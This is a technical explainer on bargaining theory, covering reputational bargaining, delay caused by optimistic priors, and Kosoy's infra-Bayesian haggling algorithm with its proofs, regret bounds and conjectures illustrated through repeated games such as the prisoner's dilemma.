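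Concession is gradual here only in that its timing is random. Each agent demands 0.6, never 0.55 or 0.5, until one of them suddenly accepts 0.4, so the opponent sees no shrinking demands from which it could predict when bargaining will end.

### How much obstinacy costs

If both prior probabilities are 0.05, neither agent has to concede at the start, and each flexible agent expects only 0.4 of the pie. On average the agents lose at least a fifth of the pie, nearly all of it through delay, because the chance that they never agree is only 1 in 400.

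Making obstinacy rarer does not reduce the loss in this symmetric case. Even if each agent's prior that the other is obstinate is one in a million, each flexible agent still expects 0.4, because both hold out for longer. But Abreu and Gul show that the loss usually disappears as the two probabilities of obstinacy shrink in proportion. It persists only when the demands and interest rates balance exactly.

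The agents can also choose which obstinate demand to imitate, and demanding a large share is risky. Suppose both priors are 0.05, agent 1 demands 0.7 and agent 2 still demands 0.6. Agent 1's concession rate falls to 0.10 and agent 2's to 0.13, so agent 1 builds its reputation more slowly than agent 2 and has to concede at the start with probability 0.53. If many obstinate demands are possible and obstinacy is rare, flexible agents choose demands that are almost compatible. Each agent gets about half if their interest rates are equal; otherwise, the more patient agent gets more.

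Rubinstein's equilibrium gives the same division when offers are frequent and both players take equally long to make a counter-offer. If one player needs one second and the other needs two, the faster player gets two thirds of the pie, even if both are equally patient and lose almost nothing by waiting a second. In Abreu and Gul's model, such details make no difference once the agents have chosen their demands, provided both can make offers frequently. This result depends on the obstinate agents being completely rigid. The details can matter again if an agent demands 0.6 but would secretly settle for 0.48.

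Adding doubt about patience need not cause much delay. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* considers a player that does not know which of two discount rates its opponent has. It proves that the talks almost always end quickly when the obstinate types that the opponent might be never change their demands. The uninformed player then gets about what it would have got from an opponent it knew to be the more patient type.

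People also try to profit from looking obstinate. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) ran Abreu and Gul's game in the laboratory with obstinate types built in, and their subjects imitated these types. The results agreed with the theory qualitatively, which supports it less strongly than a match with the predicted concession rates would.

A flexible agent in this model also has some protection that Rubinstein's strategy lacks. Against an opponent that never lowers its demand, the flexible agent gives in by time 15 at the latest, when its 0.4 is still worth 0.09.

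### When both agents expect to be the stronger one

So far the agents have interpreted evidence in the same way and differed only in their private information. Yildiz (2003), in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, studied agents that know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In his model, one of the two agents is chosen at random in each period to make the offer. Making the offer is an advantage, as in Rubinstein's game, and each agent has its own belief about how often it will be chosen.

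In a two-period game with a pie of size 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, two agents may each be certain that they will make the last offer. The last proposer takes the whole pie, so each agent expects all of it next period, which is worth 0.9 now. Together they expect 1.8 from waiting, which no division of the pie now can give them, so they wait. One of them turns out to be wrong, and the pie has shrunk to 0.9.

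Much milder optimism is enough to make the agents wait. If each agent gives itself a 56 per cent chance of making the last offer, each expects 0.504 from waiting, and the total of 1.008 is still more than 1.

Lawyers and economists have long used differences in belief to explain why disputes go to court. Suppose a plaintiff claims 100, a trial would cost each side 10, and the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent while the defendant puts it at 40. The plaintiff expects to gain 60 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 50, so no settlement suits both.

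### Why lasting optimism can lead to immediate agreement

Yildiz proved that agents that remain this optimistic agree immediately if the deadline is far enough away. The table shows what happens when each agent is certain that it will make every remaining offer, again with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Periods in the game | What the agents together expect from waiting | First-period result |
|---|---|---|
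| 2 | 1.80 | Wait |
| 3 | 1.62 | Wait |
| 4 | 1.46 | Wait |
| 5 | 1.31 | Wait |
| 6 | 1.18 | Wait |
| 7 | 1.06 | Wait |
| 8 | 0.96 | Agree |
| 9 | 0.94 | Agree |

In a game of two to seven periods, the agents wait until the last period. With seven periods, the pie has shrunk to 0.53 by then, so they lose nearly half of it. With eight periods, each agent knows that refusing the first offer means waiting seven periods. Even an agent that is certain to get the whole pie at the end values it at only 0.48 at the start, so the first proposer offers the other agent 0.48 and keeps 0.52.

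In a nine-period game, each agent is certain that it will be the proposer next period. The most it could then keep is 0.52, because the other agent is just as optimistic and will refuse less than 0.48. A share of 0.52 next period is worth 0.47 now, so the agents together expect 0.94 from waiting. This is less than the full share of 1 they can divide now, so they can agree at once. Optimism about making the next offer matters little here because the other agent's optimism limits what the proposer can gain. The same reasoning applies to longer games.

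This theorem also covers games without a deadline, provided the agents stay optimistic and do not revise their beliefs when they see who makes the offers. If both know their optimism will soon collapse, the date of the collapse acts like a deadline, and they may wait until then to agree.

The outcome also depends on what the agents are optimistic about. Suppose each is certain that it will soon be able to leave for a deal worth 0.6 elsewhere, while the other will have no such option. Each can take its outside deal without the other's consent, so the other's optimism doesn't limit what it expects to get. Their expected payoffs from waiting a period sum to 1.08, and they wait however long the game is. But if they disagree only about the risk that the talks will break down after a refusal, they reach a deal immediately, because they would find out who was right only after the talks had ended.

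Some of these delays are wasteful even by the agents' own beliefs. In the seven-period game, each agent expects to get the whole pie at the end, which is worth 0.53 to it now. Both would prefer a contract that gives the whole pie to whoever is picked as proposer in the second period, since each is certain that it will be picked and would value the contract at 0.9. Yildiz's agents cannot propose such a contract, because an offer in his model can only be a division of the pie.

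*Bargaining over Risky Assets*, by Yıldız, finds that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium outcome if the agents can reach every efficient allocation throughout the talks. De Clippel and colleagues study contracts whose terms depend on facts that become public later, such as whether a chip supplier can deliver its newest model when production starts. Their results extend to agents without a common prior. Both sides must be able to verify the relevant fact when they carry out the contract, and often no such fact would settle a disagreement about who is stronger.

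### Waiting for the other agent to learn

Optimism causes delay again when the agents can learn. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz let the agents update their beliefs each time they see who makes an offer. Each agent thinks it is stronger and expects the evidence to show it, so each waits for the other to be convinced.

Suppose agent 1 starts as if it had seen ten earlier offers and made eight of them, while agent 2 starts as if it had seen ten and agent 1 had made two. Each therefore initially gives itself an 80 per cent chance of making any future offer. After t more offers, of which agent 1 made m, agent 1 estimates its own chance at (8 + m)/(10 + t), and agent 2 estimates agent 1's chance at (2 + m)/(10 + t). These estimates differ by 6/(10 + t), regardless of who made the offers.

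With a discount factor of 0.99, solving Yildiz's equations for this case gives an agreement after 11 periods of delay, by which time the agents have lost about 10 per cent of the pie. Both know from the start when they will agree. They cannot settle earlier on the same terms, because the terms will depend on who makes the offers in the meantime, and each agent expects to make those offers itself.

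The agents settle when they have almost stopped learning, long before their estimates agree. After 11 periods the gap between their estimates is still 0.29. Yildiz calls optimism negligible when it is too small to delay agreement under any pattern of beliefs. Here the gap would have to fall to about 0.01, which would not happen until period 584. The agents settle earlier because each new offer changes the other agent's estimate so little that the loss from waiting for it exceeds the gain.

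Firmer beliefs therefore lead to faster agreement. If the agents start with the same estimates but hold them as firmly as if they had watched a hundred offers instead of ten, they agree immediately. Less patience also speeds up agreement. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the original ten observations, the agents again agree immediately.

Some evidence from real disputes fits this account. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) describes how Watanabe fitted a similar model to Florida malpractice cases from 1985 to 1999. The average time from filing to settlement was 6.6 quarters in the model and 7.4 in the data. Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially put their own chance of winning at 96 per cent and defendants put it at 30 per cent, while plaintiffs actually won about half the time. These beliefs were inferred from the model rather than surveyed, so they depend on its assumption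 that optimism explains the delays. Farber and Bazerman had earlier argued that optimism alone cannot explain why disputes settle more often when an arbitrator must choose one side's final offer than when the arbitrator can impose any compromise.

### What the agents still have to know in common

Yildiz drops the common prior about who will make the offers, but both of his agents still know the rules and the discount factor. Each also knows exactly what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. His immediate-agreement theorem can fail without this knowledge.

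For example, suppose agent 1 is certain that it will make every offer, and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that agent 2 believes the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, agent 1 does best to offer nothing, which agent 2 would accept if it shared this belief. But if agent 2 believes that it will make the next offer, it expects to get 0.1 next period, worth 0.09 now, so it refuses. If beliefs are private, an agent also has a reason to appear more optimistic than it is, because the other agent gives more to an opponent it believes to be optimistic. Yildiz expects this to cause delays like those in the war of attrition.

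Like Rubinstein's equilibrium, these predictions rely on long chains of reasoning. Yildiz shows that if the agents can rely on each other's rationality for only the next k periods, and through only k levels of "each is certain that the other is certain", their payoffs are within δ^k of the equilibrium payoffs, where δ is the discount factor. If δ = 0.9, k must be at least 44 for this bound to guarantee payoffs within 0.01 of equilibrium.

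The Coase conjecture requires the buyer to know what the seller believes about the buyer's possible values, because the buyer has to predict the next price cut. Abreu and Gul's agents must hold the same beliefs about the interest rates, the list of possible obstinate demands and the probability of each. An error in the list can be worse than an error in the probabilities. Suppose a flexible agent demands 0.6 and believes that an obstinate opponent could only demand 0.6, but the opponent's developer has fixed its demand at 0.7. The flexible agent concludes that the opponent is also flexible and will give in at any moment. This is the grain-of-truth problem again. Because the agent gave an obstinate demand of 0.7 zero probability, it keeps waiting and gets nothing, although it could have had 0.3 by accepting at the start.

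## Infra-Bayesian haggling: the algorithm and what is proved

If an agent's hypotheses do not include its opponent's true behaviour, the agent may wait forever for a concession. Adding more hypotheses does not solve this, because an opponent as complex as the agent can behave in ways the agent cannot fully model (the grain-of-truth problem). Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for bargaining through repeated play instead uses hypotheses that describe the opponent only in part.

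A scholar at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, expanded a draft by Kosoy into the 2024 post *Infra-Bayesian haggling*. The post contains the algorithm, two propositions with proofs, and several conjectures about the outcomes the algorithm leads to.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

A Bayesian hypothesis about another player gives a probability for everything that player might do, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities unspecified. For example, an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma might consider the hypothesis that the other player cooperates with probability at least 0.7 in every round. This is true of a player who always cooperates, and also of one whose probability of cooperating moves between 0.7 and 1 on a schedule too complicated for the agent to work out. Formally, the hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions.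 The agent's uncertainty about which of them applies in a given round is called Knightian, meaning that the agent assigns no probabilities to the possibilities.

The agent values each course of action by its worst case. If it defects, the worst distribution in the set gives it 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. If it cooperates, the worst case is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. So under this hypothesis the agent defects, and the hypothesis has a value of 2.4.

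Both ideas are older than infra-Bayesianism. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) cites Ellsberg for representing beliefs by convex sets, and Gilboa and Schmeidler for deriving the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Alex Appel built a theory of sequential decisions on these ideas. According to an interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021), they wanted to handle environments outside everything the agent can consider, and environments that can simulate what the agent will do.

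### Finite-state hypotheses

The haggling post uses a simpler kind of hypothesis that contains no probabilities, called a sharp infra-RDP (RDP stands for "regular decision process"). It has these parts:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- the agent's possible actions, and its possible observations, which here are the other player's actions;
- for each state s and action a, a set B(s, a) of observations that may follow;
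- a rule T(s, a, o) that gives the next state after action a and observation o.

"Sharp" means that the hypothesis only separates possible observations from impossible ones. A single observation outside the set B(s, a) therefore refutes it.

Tit-for-tat fits this format with two states, which record whether the agent cooperated or defected in the previous round. Each state allows exactly one observation, so this hypothesis determines the observation in every round. The least specific hypothesis, which the post writes as ⊤ ("top"), has one state that allows every observation. No experience can refute ⊤, so an agent that includes it never runs out of hypotheses. It also covers opponents that the other hypotheses cannot describe, such as one that defects at random 1 per cent of the time.

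The agent's payoff from the whole game is a weighted average of its payoffs per round. With a discount factor γ, round n has weight (1 − γ)γⁿ, so a constant payoff of 2 per round is worth 2. The value of a hypothesis is the most the agent can secure if the hypothesis is true and everything it leaves open goes as badly as possible. One can compute it by solving this equation for every state:

V(s) = max over a of min over o in B(s, a) of [(1 − γ) r(a, o) + γ V(T(s, a, o))],

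where r(a, o) is the agent's payoff in the current round. The maximising actions form the agent's best policy. The agent needs to know its own payoffs for this calculation, but not the other player's.

### Resets and passwords

The post requires every hypothesis to be resettable, meaning that the agent can return to the starting state from any state. This requirement is needed because some opponents never forgive a defection. A "grim" player, for example, cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. An agent that began by testing whether it could exploit a grim player would lose any chance of cooperation with its first move, so the corresponding hypothesis is not resettable. Tit-for-tat is resettable, because the agent can return to the starting state by cooperating once.

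Much of the argument for efficient outcomes depends on password hypotheses. A password is a sequence of the agent's own actions. The other player may do anything while the agent enters it, but must then follow a fixed pattern for as long as the agent follows its own part. If the agent makes a wrong move, it returns to the starting state and must enter the password again.

For the password "defect", the hypothesis has two states, s₀ and s₁. In s₀ the other player may do anything, and the agent reaches s₁ by defecting. In s₁, if the agent cooperates, the other player must cooperate too, and the state stays s₁. If the agent defects in s₁, the other player may do anything and the state returns to s₀. The best policy is to defect once and then cooperate forever. In the worst case the agent gets 1 in the first round and 2 in every later round, so the value is 1 + γ, which approaches 2 as γ approaches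 1.

The pattern after a password can also be a loop. For example, the other player can always cooperate while the agent alternates between cooperating and defecting, which gives the agent an average payoff of 2.5.

### The algorithm

Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. The post suggests including every hypothesis below some limit of complexity, with a prior that favours simple ones. The two agents may have different lists and different priors. Each then repeats the following steps:

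1. Keep the hypotheses that are consistent with everything observed so far.
2. Among these, find the ones with the highest value.
3. If several tie, draw one at random, in proportion to its prior probability.
4. Compute the best policy for this hypothesis.
5. Follow the policy until an observation refutes the hypothesis, then return to step 1.

The agent is pessimistic about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but optimistic in choosing between hypotheses, and this optimism makes it explore. If a high-value hypothesis is true, the agent benefits, and if it is false, the agent either finds out or gets the high payoff anyway. The post calls the method an Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, a type of learning algorithm that tries the option with the best payoff still consistent with the evidence.

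An agent's demand at any moment is the value of the hypothesis it is using. Each refutation removes a hypothesis from the list, so the highest remaining value, and therefore the demand, never rises. The demand stays level until experience has refuted every hypothesis with that value, then falls. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent might start with a hypothesis worth 3 ("the other player always cooperates"), then move to loops worth 2.5, passwords worth 2, and finally ⊤, which is worth 1.

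This resembles the monotonic concession protocol, but the agents never announce their demands, and a lower demand doesn't always benefit the other player. For example, an agent that lowers its demand from 2 to 1 has stopped trying to cooperate, which makes the other player worse off.

Observations can refute any hypothesis on the list except ⊤, so an agent with 100 hypotheses switches hypotheses at most 99 times before its search ends. Once the agents stop switching, each follows one fixed policy with finitely many states, and their play settles into a repeating cycle.

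### A run of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each agent has four hypotheses: that the other player always cooperates, the password "defect", the password "defect, defect", and ⊤. Both passwords lead to lasting cooperation. Agent 1 draws the shorter password first and agent 2 draws the longer one first. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, so the passwords are D and DD.

| Round | Agent 1's hypothesis | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2's hypothesis | Agent 2 plays | Payoffs | Refuted |
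|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always cooperates | D | Always cooperates | D | 1, 1 | Both |
| 1 | Password D | D | Password DD | D | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 2 | Password D | C | Password DD | D | 0, 3 | Agent 1's |
| 3 | Password DD | D | Password DD | C | 3, 0 | Agent 2's |
| 4 | Password DD | D | Password D | D | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 5 onwards | Password DD | C | Password D | C | 2, 2 | Neither |

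In round 0 each agent tries to exploit the other and fails. Agent 1 finishes its first password in round 1 and cooperates in round 2, but agent 2 is still entering its own password and defects. In round 3 agent 2 cooperates, but agent 1 is entering its second password and defects. Both agents finish their second passwords in round 4, and from round 5 onwards each sees exactly the cooperation it expects.

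Neither agent has a program that recognises the other's password. They cooperate because they happened to finish at the same time. From then on, each agent's cooperation confirms the other's hypothesis, so neither has a reason to stop.

The prior decides whether agent 2 tries the password D or DD first, because the run compares passwords by their values in the limit as γ approaches 1, where both are worth 2. With γ = 0.99, D would be worth 1.99 and DD 1.98, so both agents would try D first and cooperate from round 2. With these two lists, the agents end in cooperation whatever order they draw. Cooperation starts in round 2 if both draw D first, in round 3 if both draw DD first, and in round 5 otherwise.

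A small change to one list can prevent agreement. Suppose agent 2's second password is "cooperate, defect" instead of "defect", and neither agent has any other passwords. The first four rounds are the same. In round 4, agent 1 finishes DD while agent 2 plays the first action of its new password. In round 5, agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, which refutes agent 1's last password. Agent 1 falls back on ⊤ and defects in round 6, just as agent 2 cooperates, so agent 2's last password fails too. From round 7 on, both defect and get 1 per round.

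They would have cooperated from round 3 if agent 1 had drawn DD first, whichever password agent 2 had drawn. So if agent 1's two orders are equally likely, these agents have a 50% chance of ending in permanent mutual defection, even though both have hypotheses that lead to cooperation.

When an agent adopts a hypothesis in these runs, it starts the hypothesis in its first state and tests it only from then on. The post's main proof instead tracks the state of every hypothesis from round 0. The defection in round 0 would then count towards the passwords, and the agents in both runs would cooperate from round 4. Whether two agents agree can therefore depend on when they start tracking each hypothesis's state.

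### Proposition 1: a true hypothesis is enough

The post proves that a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the value of any true hypothesis on its list. In full, the proposition assumes that:

- the list is finite and consists of resettable sharp infra-RDPs;
- some hypothesis h on the list is true of the other players' behaviour;
- the prior gives h a positive probability.

Then, as γ approaches 1, the agent's worst-case expected payoff approaches a limit at least as high as the limit of h's value. The worst case is over all behavior by the others that is consistent with h. If several hypotheses are true, the guarantee holds for the one with the highest value.

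The main difficulty in the proof is showing that false hypotheses do little harm. No observation refutes the true hypothesis h, so it remains available at every step. Any hypothesis that the agent prefers to h therefore has at least as high a value. If the agent adopts a false hypothesis g, everything that happens is consistent with g until an observation refutes it, so we can follow the agent through g's states until then.

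Whenever the agent returns to an earlier state, the rounds in between form a cycle. Because g allows everything that happened in the cycle, it also allows the cycle to repeat forever. The agent's policy guarantees g's value against everything g allows, including this repetition, so the average payoff within the cycle cannot be much below g's value, which is at least h's value. The payoff may fall slightly below g's value because the cycle may begin in a state other than g's starting state. Resettability keeps this gap small, since the agent could always have returned to the starting state within a limited number of rounds.

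For example, suppose the other player cooperates for a thousand rounds and then always defects. The hypothesis that it always cooperates is false, but the agent gets the full 3 per round for as long as its observations are consistent with that hypothesis.

This leaves the rounds that belong to no cycle. If a hypothesis has N states, the agent cannot go through more than N rounds without revisiting one, so there are only a limited number of such rounds for each hypothesis. Adding up the possible losses gives

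payoff ≥ V(h) − 3(1 − γ) × |H| × N² × R,

where |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the difference between the agent's best and worst payoffs in a round. Everything after 1 − γ is a constant, so the loss disappears as γ approaches 1.

The agent can use a false hypothesis forever and still get at least V(h), as long as its observations never contradict that hypothesis.

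### How patient the agent has to be

The bound is weak for an agent that is only moderately patient. In the first run above, there are four hypotheses with at most three states, and payoffs range from 0 to 3, so the possible loss is 324 × (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 3.24, more than the whole range of payoffs, so the bound guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.9999 it is about 0.03. The actual loss from the search was much smaller, about 0.04 of each agent's overall payoff when γ = 0.99, because its payoffs in rounds 0 to 4 add up to 6, compared with 10 from constant cooperation.

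Longer lists require far more patience. There are 2,046 passwords of length 1 to 10 in the prisoner's dilemma. If an agent's list contains all of them, ⊤, and the hypothesis that the other player always cooperates, the bound on its loss is about 2.2 million × (1 − γ). To bring this bound below 0.01, the agent would have to care about payoffs more than 200 million rounds away.

Real losses may again be much smaller. Against a player who always defects, an agent that enters each of these passwords from the beginning loses 1 each time it cooperates, either as part of a password or to test whether the password worked. These losses total about 11,000 over the whole search, which is a small fraction of 2.2 million but still a large loss for learning that the other player never cooperates.

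The proof tracks hypotheses from round 0, so Proposition 1 does not automatically apply to an implementation that restarts them, as the runs above do. Suppose that the other player responds to the password "defect", and the agent has just defected while using a different hypothesis. The other player is now ready to cooperate. If the agent adopts the password hypothesis and starts it from the beginning, it defects again, which resets the other player. The agent then cooperates and may see the other player defect, in which case it wrongly rejects a true hypothesis.

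### Proposition 2: growing lists

Proposition 1 covers only hypotheses on a finite list, but there are infinitely many sharp infra-RDPs. Proposition 2 extends the guarantee to all of them by giving more patient agents longer lists.

The construction arranges all the hypotheses in a sequence h₁, h₂, h₃, …, which is possible because each has a finite description. An agent may use the first k hypotheses only if γ is high enough to keep its loss relative to each of them at or below 1/k. By Proposition 1, such a γ exists for every k. As γ approaches 1, the list grows to include any given hypothesis, and the bound on the loss shrinks towards zero. If a hypothesis is true, the agent's payoff in the limit is therefore at least that hypothesis's value.

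The post states this for all sharp infra-RDPs. Since the proof relies on Proposition 1, the sequence should contain only resettable ones.

Proposition 2 describes a family of agents, one for each discount factor, each with a fixed list of hypotheses. It does not provide a single agent that keeps adding hypotheses as it plays and eventually learns any of them. The post leaves open how to build such an agent, and points out that two of them that had settled into cooperation would sometimes add a more ambitious hypothesis and deviate to test it. This might refute the hypothesis on which the other agent's cooperation depends. The post expresses the hope that the agents would then settle again using new, longer passwords.

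### The security payoff

When two haggling agents play each other, neither can count on having a true password hypothesis. Only ⊤ is certain to be true, because it allows everything. The guarantee below is an inference from Proposition 1 rather than a separate theorem in the post.

Under ⊤, the other player may choose the worst possible response in every round. The value of ⊤ is therefore

max over a of min over o of r(a, o),

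the highest payoff that the agent can secure with a single fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, from always defecting. So a patient haggling agent gets at least about 1 per round, even against an opponent that knows its list, its prior and every hypothesis it draws. The agent may fall below 1 in some rounds while it tests passwords, but the total loss is bounded.

In some games an agent can secure more by randomising than by making any fixed choice. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Any fixed choice can lose every time, so the value of ⊤ is −1. An agent that tosses a fair coin each round averages 0 whatever the other player does, provided the other player cannot see the coin before choosing. Its security payoff is therefore 0, but Proposition 1 guarantees only −1. A haggling agent that has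 fallen back on ⊤ might show heads forever, and an opponent that noticed this would win every round.

Adding a coin toss to the agent's policy would not by itself raise the value of ⊤. In the post's definitions, the other players' response may depend on the agent's action in the same round, so the worst case includes an opponent who sees how the coin landed. The hypothesis would also have to exclude opponents who see the result before choosing. One way is to treat "show heads with probability one half" as an action and allow only outcomes in which the two coins are independent. Such a hypothesis involves probabilities, so it is no longer sharp.

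### Hypotheses with probabilities

A single observation may not refute a hypothesis that contains probabilities. For example, one defection does not refute the hypothesis that the other player cooperates at least 90 per cent of the time, and even ten in a row are only strong evidence against it. The 2024 post leaves this case to future work. Kosoy's later papers supply some of the missing theory, though for one learner facing an arbitrary environment.

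*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that chooses an action and observes an outcome in each of T rounds. A model gives a convex set of outcome distributions for each action. The environment may choose any distribution from the true model's set, based on the whole history. The agent's regret is T times the true model's worst-case value, minus the agent's expected total reward. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, much as the loss in Proposition 1 does when γ approaches 1.

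Their algorithm replaces refutation with a running score. It forecasts the outcome of each action and adds up how far these forecasts have been from what each model allows. When a model's total exceeds a threshold, the algorithm drops the model. For a finite list, the threshold can be ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of models and δ is the accepted probability of error. With 2,048 models and δ = 0.01, the threshold is about 12.9. Doubling the number of models adds only 0.7 to it, whereas in Proposition 1 it doubles the bound on the loss.

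The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market in which each model has a bettor that makes money if the model is true and the market contradicts it. These bettors alone don't stop the market from overestimating rewards. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the real reward is always 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor gains nothing, and the agent keeps expecting too high a reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

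One of Appel and Kosoy's applications is the robust Markov decision process, which is close to the finite-state hypotheses used in haggling. It has a finite set of states and, for each state and action, a set of possible distributions over the reward and the next state. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a regret bound of H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

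The result does not directly extend Proposition 1 to stochastic hypotheses, because every episode starts from the same state. In haggling, a password entered once may need to affect the rest of the game, and a model that restarts after H steps cannot represent this. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak address the computational problem in a simpler setting without states. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis uses linear equations to constrain an action's average outcome. Their learner runs in polynomial time. Over T rounds, its regret is proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can achieve substantially lower regret in this setting.

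A preliminary version of their algorithm shows how it resembles haggling. The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible and, once the guess covers every action, picks the action with the best worst case. It plays this action for a block of rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the guess, the learner enlarges the guess to include it. Enlarging the guess only adds possible outcomes, so the best worst case can fall but never rise, like a haggling agent's demand. The faster version ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current guess is strong enough.

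Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite set. This matters for games because an opponent's mixtures of three or more actions form a simplex. If the learner has only a few actions and the hypotheses have no memory, a standard algorithm called Exp3 still works efficiently. But a haggling agent chooses between policies that depend on the history of play, and the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

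## Where haggling leads two players, and what similar learners have done

Two haggling agents eventually stop switching hypotheses and settle into a repeating cycle, but neither proposition determines whether that cycle is efficient. The same two agents can cooperate forever or defect forever, depending on the order in which they draw their passwords. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* offers two conjectures about where the agents settle, with informal arguments for both.

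### When one outcome is best for everyone

The first conjecture covers games with only one efficient outcome. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbit. Suppose a hunter who goes after rabbit always gets 1, two who hunt stag together get 3 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting stag together is the only efficient outcome. A game's only efficient outcome must be each player's favourite, so the players have nothing to bargain over and only have to coordinate.

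The conjecture assumes that:

- each hypothesis on an agent's list has at most N states;
- password hypotheses keep at least a fixed share α of each agent's prior, however large N becomes;
- the passwords vary enough in length.

The probability that the agents converge to the efficient outcome should then approach 1 as N grows.

An agent takes roughly N rounds to refute a hypothesis. If a fraction α of new hypotheses are passwords, the agent finishes entering a password about every N/α rounds. If we divide time into windows of that length, the point in the window at which each agent finishes shifts from one window to the next like a random walk. When both agents finish in the same round, each sees the cooperation it expects, and they stop searching.

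With α = 0.1 and N = 10, a window has 100 rounds, so two agents have 10,000 possible pairs of positions but only about 1,000 passwords each. With N = 20, there are 40,000 pairs and about a million passwords. The number of passwords grows exponentially and the number of pairs only as N², so agents with long enough lists should meet before they run out of passwords. Passwords have to take different amounts of time to enter and test, because otherwise an agent that started one round behind would stay one round behind.

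The argument also assumes that agents try the passwords in random order, which is true only if the passwords tie in value. At any discount factor below 1, shorter passwords are generally worth slightly more, so agents would try them roughly from shortest to longest, and the random walk would no longer describe their behavior. Trying the most valuable hypotheses first can help in the stag hunt. If both lists contain the hypothesis that the other player always hunts stag, both agents try it first because it is worth exactly 3, more than any password, and they succeed in round 0.

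### The prisoner's dilemma with similar and different priors

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents do have something to bargain over. Both start with hypotheses that promise a payoff of 3, but they can't both get 3. Each agent lowers its demand as it refutes these hypotheses. According to the post, the outcome should depend on how quickly each agent's demand falls, and so on how many ambitious hypotheses it has.

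Suppose agent 1 has ten hypotheses at each of the values 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2 and 1.5, plus ⊤ and a few others worth 1. Agent 2 has the same values but may have more hypotheses at each, and both agents refute hypotheses at the same pace. The table shows when some pattern of play can first satisfy both agents' demands.

| Agent 2's hypotheses per level | Refutations by each agent | Demands at that point |
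|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 2, 2 |
| 12 | 36 | 2, 2 |
| 15 | 40 | 1.5, 2.25 |
| 40 | 50 | 1, 2.5 |

Agents with similar priors reach (2, 2), where both cooperate in every round. When agent 2 has 15 hypotheses per level, it still demands 2.25 while agent 1 demands 2, and no pattern meets both demands. Agent 1 runs out of hypotheses worth 2 first, so it lowers its demand to 1.5. They can then settle on a pattern in which agent 1 always cooperates and agent 2 defects in one round out of four.

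When agent 2 has 40 hypotheses per level, agent 1's demand falls to 1. The agents could still settle on (1, 2.5), with agent 1 always cooperating and agent 2 cooperating every other round. But ⊤ is also worth 1 to agent 1, it is simple enough to have a high prior, and nothing can refute it. Once agent 1 adopts ⊤, it defects forever, and agent 2 refutes one hypothesis after another until it defects too. According to the post, (1, 1) is therefore the more probable result.

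### The two-player conjecture and haggling equilibrium

The second conjecture is that in any two-player game, the agents' final cycle is either close to an efficient outcome or one in which one agent plays its minimax strategy (here, the fixed action with the best worst case) and the other plays a best reply.

Kosoy uses the term "haggling equilibrium" for the stable outcomes that haggling agents are expected to reach. With two players, the definition gives two cases. The players may jointly settle on an outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed action, where no other feasible outcome is better for both. Or one player may lock in its safest action alone, and the other then chooses its best response.

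In the prisoner's dilemma, the haggling equilibria are the efficient edge from (1, 2.5) through (2, 2) to (2.5, 1), and the point (1, 1). This is a much narrower prediction than Nash equilibrium gives. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above their security payoffs as a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, including the whole area between the efficient edge and (1, 1).

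As written, the second conjecture lacks a necessary condition on the agents' lists. Suppose each agent has only ⊤ and the hypothesis that the other will alternate between cooperating and defecting as long as the agent does the same. This hypothesis is worth 1.5, so both agents adopt it, alternate in step, and never see anything that refutes it. They get 1.5 each, which is neither efficient nor the result of a minimax strategy. In the post, agents hold every hypothesis below some complexity limit, which rules out such short lists, but nobody has worked out how rich the lists must be.

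### Two friends and two pubs

In the battle of the sexes, which the post retells with pubs, two friends want to meet but prefer different pubs. Suppose meeting at your own favourite is worth 4, meeting at the other's favourite 3, sitting alone at your own favourite 2, and sitting alone at the other's favourite 1. Both agents begin by demanding 4. If they lower their demands at a similar pace, they might take turns and average 3.5 each. Any other split of visits between the pubs is also efficient, because the payoffs add up to 7 whenever the friends meet.

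The second case of the conjecture is harmless here. An agent that runs out of hypotheses and falls back on ⊤ goes to its own favourite pub every time, since this guarantees it 2. The other agent then does best by joining it, and the payoffs are 4 and 3. The first agent gets more than it would have got by taking turns, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the same fallback destroys cooperation.

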